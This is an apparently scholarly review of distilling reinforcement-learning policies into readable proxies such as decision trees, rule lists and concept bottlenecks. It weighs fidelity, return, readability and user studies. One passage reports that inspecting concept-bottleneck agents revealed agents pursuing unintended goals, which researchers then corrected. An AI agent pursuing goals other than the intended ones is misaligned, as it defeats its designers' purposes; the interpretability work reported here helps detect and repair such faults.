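In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a PPO expert that prevents overloads in a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The expert chooses from 219 actions, most of which change how equipment is connected at the substations. They recorded only states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit, and sampled three of the expert's actions in each state. They used these data to train a decision tree with 100 leaves and a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 much larger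 trees.

They then ran all the policies on 100 new episodes, each lasting up to three simulated weeks. In the table, "top three" means the expert's most probable action was among the proxy's three highest-ranked.

| | Expert | Tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, first choice | – | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| Agreement, top three | – | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| Average return | 4,530 | 5,584 | 5,581 |
| Episodes completed | 37 | 59 | 59 |

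The forest can represent more complicated rules than the tree but agreed with the expert less often. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect that the sampled labels made it harder to train, since the same state could appear with several different actions. The tree's 99.9% is also less impressive than it looks, because two actions dominate the expert's choices. A fixed list of the expert's three most common actions might score well too, but the study doesn't include that baseline.

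The 15-point gap in first-choice agreement made no visible difference to control. The tree ran for 472,802 steps in total and the forest for 472,804, even though they must have chosen different actions in at least 15% of the test states. Either most of those differences were harmless, or the two policies rarely reached the states where they differed, which is possible because the test states came from the expert's runs.

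Both proxies beat the expert by about 23%. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that the expert was only partly trained and sampled its actions from its probabilities, whereas the proxies always took their top-ranked action. But removing randomness does not always help. In KeyDoor, Garrido-Merchán found that experts whose training stopped early lost about 0.47 in return, out of a possible 0.81, when they always took their most probable action. A proxy that agreed perfectly with those actions would have had the same loss. Running the grid expert without randomness would show how much of the proxies' gain came from removing randomness alone.

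In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) judged a proxy mainly by whether it completed the task. The expert balances a pole by applying a continuously variable force to a cart. The proxy is a tree of depth 7, with at most 128 leaves. One of its inputs combines the pole's angle with its angular velocity, so that a single test can draw a diagonal boundary. They added noise to the expert's actions while recording to obtain examples of recovery.

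The tree kept the pole up for 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, as the expert did. (Fifty successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.) But the expert held the pole nearly vertical with small, smooth corrections, while the tree kept reversing the force and let the pole swing between two angles. The paper gives these angles as about ±0.5 radians, which cannot be right because an episode fails at ±0.209.

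The reward is 1 for every step in which the pole stays up, so constant switching between actions doesn't by itself lower the return. But Al-Tamari and Kadour expect that it would cause severe wear on a real machine.

### Replacing the expert or describing it

A proxy rarely outscores its expert. It happened in only one of Ringer and Tokic's ten tasks, LunarLander. Several of the outscored experts were weak or only partly trained. This fits the identity, because when an expert already acts optimally, no different action can have a positive advantage.

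If the proxy is going to replace the expert, a higher return is welcome. Garrido-Merchán edits the rule lists and keeps only changes that raise the return. In KeyDoor with partly trained experts, this produced what the paper calls "a repaired program rather than a faithful clone". The edits raised the typical return from 0.60 to the optimum of 0.81, while disagreement with the expert's top action rose from 29% to 32%.

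If the proxy is meant to show what the expert does, outscoring the expert is a failure, because the two must be acting differently. Equal scores do not prove that the proxy copies the expert well either, because gains in some states can cancel losses in others.

Qian and colleagues use return as the primary measure and agreement as a secondary diagnostic, which is sensible for choosing a replacement for the expert. But their stated purpose is to make the expert's decisions understandable. For that, agreement over the states the expert visits should come first, with a separate figure for states where a mistake would have serious consequences. In LunarLander, the logistic regression earns almost twice the expert's return but picks a different action from the expert in 27% of states.

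An auditor who studied the power-grid tree in place of the expert would misjudge which inputs the expert responds to and overlook some of its failures. In Dmitruka and Freivalds's tests, the expert relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the equipment was connected. The expert failed to complete 63 of the 100 episodes and the tree only 41, so an auditor who checked only the episodes the tree failed would miss at least 22 of the expert's failures.

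## Whether people need to understand the abstract states

An auditor who studies a proxy instead of the expert needs the proxy to choose the same actions as the expert. Whether the auditor also needs to know what the abstract states represent is a separate question. Two decision trees from Qian and colleagues illustrate the difference.

The tree for Ms. Pac-Man tests features that a convolutional network computes from the screen. In one state, it checks that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and then takes action 7. These steps are easy to follow, but nobody knows what feature 13 measures. The tree for LunarLander instead tests physical quantities. It fires the main engine when the lander is falling faster than 0.1 and its angular velocity is at most 0.02. A person can picture that situation and judge whether firing the engine makes sense.

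People can therefore read the Ms. Pac-Man tree's policy but not its states, whereas they can read both in the LunarLander tree. When Qian and colleagues had a language model explain the Ms. Pac-Man decision in plain words, it only restated the tests, saying that feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two features were below theirs. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees, by contrast, use named features but have far too many leaves for anyone to read in full.

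### The case for putting replication first

Let F(φ) be the highest fidelity, on some chosen measure, that any proxy over φ's abstract states can reach. Let Φ be the set of all abstraction functions up to a given size, and R the readable ones among them. Since R is part of Φ,

max F(φ) over R ≤ max F(φ) over Φ.

Requiring the states to be readable can therefore never raise the best attainable fidelity, and it will often lower it, because reinforcement learning does not favour distinctions that people have names for. Danesh and colleagues' minimal machines kept their Atari scores while merging frames that look unrelated to human eyes.

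Several uses of a proxy do not seem to need readable states. A proxy used as a low-compute controller only has to be small, fast and good at the task. An engineer can predict the expert's action in a given state by running the proxy and looking at its output.

Formal verification is similar, except that someone has to state the property to be proved, such as "the pole never leans too far", so the variables in that property must have a meaning. In Delgrange and colleagues' binary codes, only the label bits need a meaning, since only a program uses the other bits.

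Shields, which are programs that block unsafe actions, are a practical example. Engineers generate them automatically with formal methods, and a shield's safety guarantee holds even though people find its decisions hard to interpret. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* still treats this difficulty as a problem to solve, on the grounds that trust requires understanding as well as guarantees.

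### Three replies

The inequality concerns the best φ that exists, but an engineer has to find one from limited data. Suppose a system has 20 yes-or-no features and two actions, and the engineer has 1,000 independent samples of the expert's choices. If the engineer considers K proxies, then with 95% confidence each one's disagreement rate on new states exceeds its rate in the sample by at most

√(ln(20K) / 2,000).

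Only 40 proxies copy a single feature or its opposite, so the margin for them is about 6 percentage points. Allowing every possible proxy raises K to 2^1,048,576, which pushes the margin far above 100 points, so the sample provides no guarantee.

A restriction can thus improve the proxy that the engineer actually finds, if one of the remaining candidates fits the expert well. Features that people have names for often meet this condition because they carry knowledge about the task. Farooq and Iqbal's hand-designed features, for example, increased agreement with the expert more than deeper trees did. But the margin depends on K, not on what the features mean, and the engineer could delete all the names after training without changing the policy's actions. This reply therefore supports building φ from meaningful features, but it doesn't show that anyone has to understand the finished states.

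Another reply is that tests measure fidelity only on sampled states, so a reader may notice an error that the samples miss. Suppose a Pong expert follows the ball, and the opponent's paddle usually stays level with the ball. A proxy that follows the opponent's paddle would agree with the expert in nearly every recorded state but fail against an opponent who plays differently. A reader would suspect this problem if the rules mentioned the "opponent's paddle", but not if they mentioned only "feature 13". *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* argues more generally that policies for driving or medicine should be open to inspection before deployment.

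People can also miss failures when they read a policy. The cart-pole trees of König and colleagues have named variables, but it seems very unlikely that anyone would have found their rarest failures by reading them. People are better at noticing that a rule depends on the wrong thing, while programs are better at finding rare numerical cases that violate a property someone has already written down.

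Understanding the abstract states also helps with repair. An engineer who finds that an abstract state has a bad action can change the action without knowing what the state means, but cannot tell which other situations the change will affect. Bastani and colleagues could write the extra test that fixed their Pong tree because they knew where the ball was when the failure began. Some repairs don't need this knowledge. Garrido-Merchán keeps whatever edits raise the return, which works for faults that lower the measured return but would not catch a policy that scores well for a bad reason.

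| Use of the proxy | Must people understand the abstract states? |
|---|---|
| Running it in place of the expert | No |
| Proving a stated property | Only the variables in the property |
| Predicting the expert by computer | No |
| Predicting the expert by eye | Yes |
| Finding faults that nobody has specified | Yes |
| Repairing a fault by hand | Yes, for the states involved |

Prediction appears twice because an operator watching the game sees ghosts and pellets but needs a computer to calculate feature 13. Without that value, the operator cannot tell which leaf of the Ms. Pac-Man tree applies, however simple the tree is.

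### Measuring readability without people

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) looked for measures that a computer can take, because tests with people are expensive. They started from simulatability, which is how easily a person can work through a model's calculations. Following the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, they split it into two parts: how hard it is to work out one action by hand, and how hard it is to read the whole policy. They used the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the first, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the second.

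These numbers also depend on the software. A library may run a large matrix calculation as fast as a small one, so running time is a poor measure of the work a person would have to do. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into plain Python code, with every operation written out, and run all the programs on the same kind of processor. Without this step, policies of the same type had nearly the same readability figures even when their numbers of parameters were very different.

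Their example of an unfolded policy, for Mountain Car, computes three scores from the car's position p and velocity v:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- coast: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The policy takes the action with the highest score, which a person can find with six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons. Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, it pushes left if the car is moving left faster than about 0.009. Otherwise it pushes right, except close to top speed, where it coasts. This is roughly the rule of pushing in the direction of travel, but a person could calculate many actions correctly without noticing that rule.

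Kohler and colleagues distilled networks into four types of policy: linear policies, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees (whose tests can combine several variables) and small neural networks. These came in different sizes, making 15 variants in all. The researchers produced about 40,000 proxies for 16 tasks, including controlling simulated robots and playing versions of Atari games that supply the positions of objects instead of pixels.

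Measured by time, trees were more readable than neural networks, since choosing an action uses only one path through the tree, but measured by size, a neural network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues see these patterns' agreement with earlier user studies as support for their method, but they did not test the programs on people.

The effect of readability on return depended on the task. In LunarLander, policies could become more readable up to a point without losing return, and a small neural network offered the best compromise. In Pong, a tree did best, and only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. In Seaquest, whose states have 180 variables, none of the proxies reached the target score. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be.

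The Pong result need not contradict the inequality, which limits the best possible proxy, because training may not find that proxy. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity acted as regularisation by keeping the proxy from fitting chance patterns in the data. That would support the reply about limited data. However, they compared returns, not actions, so the results do not show how much action agreement the simpler policies lost.

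They also measured how long it took to verify the small neural networks, using 500 random queries per task. A typical query would be whether a lander close to the ground can ever fire its engine towards the ground. Verification time fell exponentially as the networks became more readable by either measure. Both measures reflect the amount of calculation, so this supports the view that verification needs small proxies, whatever their states mean.

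Neither measure reflects what a state means. The unfolded programs refer to their inputs only by number, so a policy that uses position and velocity gets the same result as one that uses features 13 and 7. The study therefore tested the readability of the policies but not of the states, even though its inputs do have meanings.

### Fifty people and four questions

Qian and colleagues tested people on a decision tree distilled from their PPO expert for Ms. Pac-Man. They gave 50 participants the tree and the feature values of four states, and asked them to work out which action the tree would take in each state. They recorded the answers and the time taken, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and Zhao had described the same design a year earlier with 30 participants, all of whom had some training in reinforcement learning.

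The paper presents accuracy, time and trust as charts, without stating averages in the text, and concludes that the method preserves human comprehension and trust. The evidence is weak, partly because the questions do not fit the tree in the same paper. That tree starts with feature 13, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. The questions fit the tree in Qian and Zhao's study, so the participants probably saw that older tree.

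In the second question, for example, feature 12 is 6,893, feature 4 is 765 and feature 2 is 6,188. These values are all below the older tree's thresholds of 14,173, 2,305 and 6,695 respectively, which leads to action 7. A person can answer correctly by making these three comparisons, without knowing anything about Ms. Pac-Man.

If all 50 people answered one question correctly, fewer than 6% of similar people would probably get it wrong. But the study has only four questions. Even if the researchers had drawn the four states at random and a participant got all of them right, that result would be compatible with mistakes on up to 53% of the tree's other states. Reducing this uncertainty would take more questions rather than more participants.

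The study also counted the tree's action, not the expert's, as the correct answer, so a participant who traces the tree perfectly can predict the expert only as well as the tree does. In the later paper, Qian and colleagues cut the printed trees to three levels for legibility but measured agreement and return on the full trees, so someone who masters a printed tree still hasn't learned the policy that matched the expert's score.

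The trust ratings are also hard to interpret, because participants rated only one tree and we can't tell whether they would have trusted a bad tree less. In both versions of the study, people could read the policy but not the abstract states it used, and both papers list the features' lack of meaning as a limitation. A closer test of understanding would be to show people the game screen and ask them what the expert will do next.

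Adding meaningful information to a proxy doesn't guarantee that people will predict the expert better. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) found that participants given two kinds of explanation together sometimes predicted the agent's next action worse than any other group. The combined explanation also demanded much more mental effort.

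### Concepts as abstract states

Some researchers try to get both meaningful states and fidelity by basing the policy's decisions on concepts that people already use. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) applies this idea to distillation. In the idea's simplest form, φ turns each ground state into a list of named properties, such as "falling fast" and "upright", and the proxy chooses its action using only that list. Each combination of properties is then an abstract state, described by the names of its properties.

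If a proxy takes only one action per combination, its highest possible action agreement with a deterministic expert is the sum over c of the largest p(c,a), where p(c,a) is the share of visited states that have combination c and in which the expert takes action a. Suppose a lander is "falling fast" and "upright" in 20% of visited states, and the expert fires the main engine in 70% of those states and a side engine in the other 30%. The proxy then disagrees with the expert in at least 6% of visited states, however much data it learns from.

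The remedy is to add a concept that separates the two cases, as Climent and colleagues did when they added a "stuck" pole to their cart-pole predicates. This works if the missing distinction has a name. Otherwise, the engineer must either accept the loss or let some unnamed information through. Unnamed information can also get through by accident. When a network outputs a concept as a real number, such as 0.83 for "falling fast", the exact value may carry information that has nothing to do with falling. The proxy may then copy the expert well while its labels mislead the reader.

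*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) has the most direct evidence that meaningful states help people find and repair faults. It introduces SCoBots, agents that make decisions through a series of readable steps, including relations between objects. Inspecting these steps helped the researchers identify previously unknown cases of misalignment, in which an agent pursued something other than the intended goal, and people could then intervene to correct them. SCoBots have the concepts built in, whereas a policy distilled from an existing network into concepts may have faults that the network lacks. An engineer who finds a fault in the distilled policy would therefore have to check whether the network behaves the same way.

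### Using readable rules to improve the expert

Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, claim that readable rules can also improve the expert. Their method distils networks with continuous actions into if-then rules over named variables. Each rule's condition can combine several variables, and its conclusion is a linear formula for the action. In Mountain Car, two rules matched the expert's return.

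1. Record the expert's runs and group the visited states into clusters.
2. Sample new states around the cluster centres and ask the expert for its action in each.
3. Fit an oblique tree with a linear formula in each leaf, dropping variables that make little difference.
4. Merge neighbouring leaves if one formula fits both nearly as well as two.
5. Refine the rules with DAgger, adding only states in which they differ clearly from the expert.

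Lopez-Miguel and colleagues look for weaknesses in the expert by mirroring some of the rules. For example, a rule for a pole that leans left becomes a rule for a pole that leans right. They then make the expert follow the mirrored rule wherever it applies and measure the return. If the return goes up, the expert was handling one side worse than the other. They try 50 random transformations for each of four ways of mirroring.

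In a task with two linked pendulums, they found an improvement 38% of the time, and the largest was 5.0%. In Swimmer, they found one 61% of the time, and the largest was 4.2%. They found none in Reacher, a robot-arm task. Ordinary decision trees did nearly as well in Hopper (improvements 89% of the time, against 92%) and slightly better in HalfCheetah (19% against 14%). The largest gain from so many attempts will tend to overestimate the true improvement.

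A program mirrors the rules, applies them and keeps what works, so no person has to read a rule. The procedure does depend on what the variables mean, because someone has to know which ones have a left and a right. Mirroring feature 13 of the Ms. Pac-Man network, for example, would make no sense. The results are therefore good evidence that meaningful variables are useful, but they do not show that anyone understood the regions of states that the rules define.

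Lopez-Miguel and colleagues assessed readability by counting parameters and by asking six language models to rate the rules from 1 to 5 on 15 questions. For Mountain Car, their rules averaged 4.3 and an ordinary tree averaged 2.1. All six models preferred the rules to trees in seven of nine tasks, but they split evenly on Hopper and HalfCheetah, the two with the most complex robots. The abstract states have named variables, so people might well be able to read them, but the slanted boundaries mix several variables. They leave a survey of people for future work, and a high rating from a language model does not show that a person could use the rules to predict what the expert will do.
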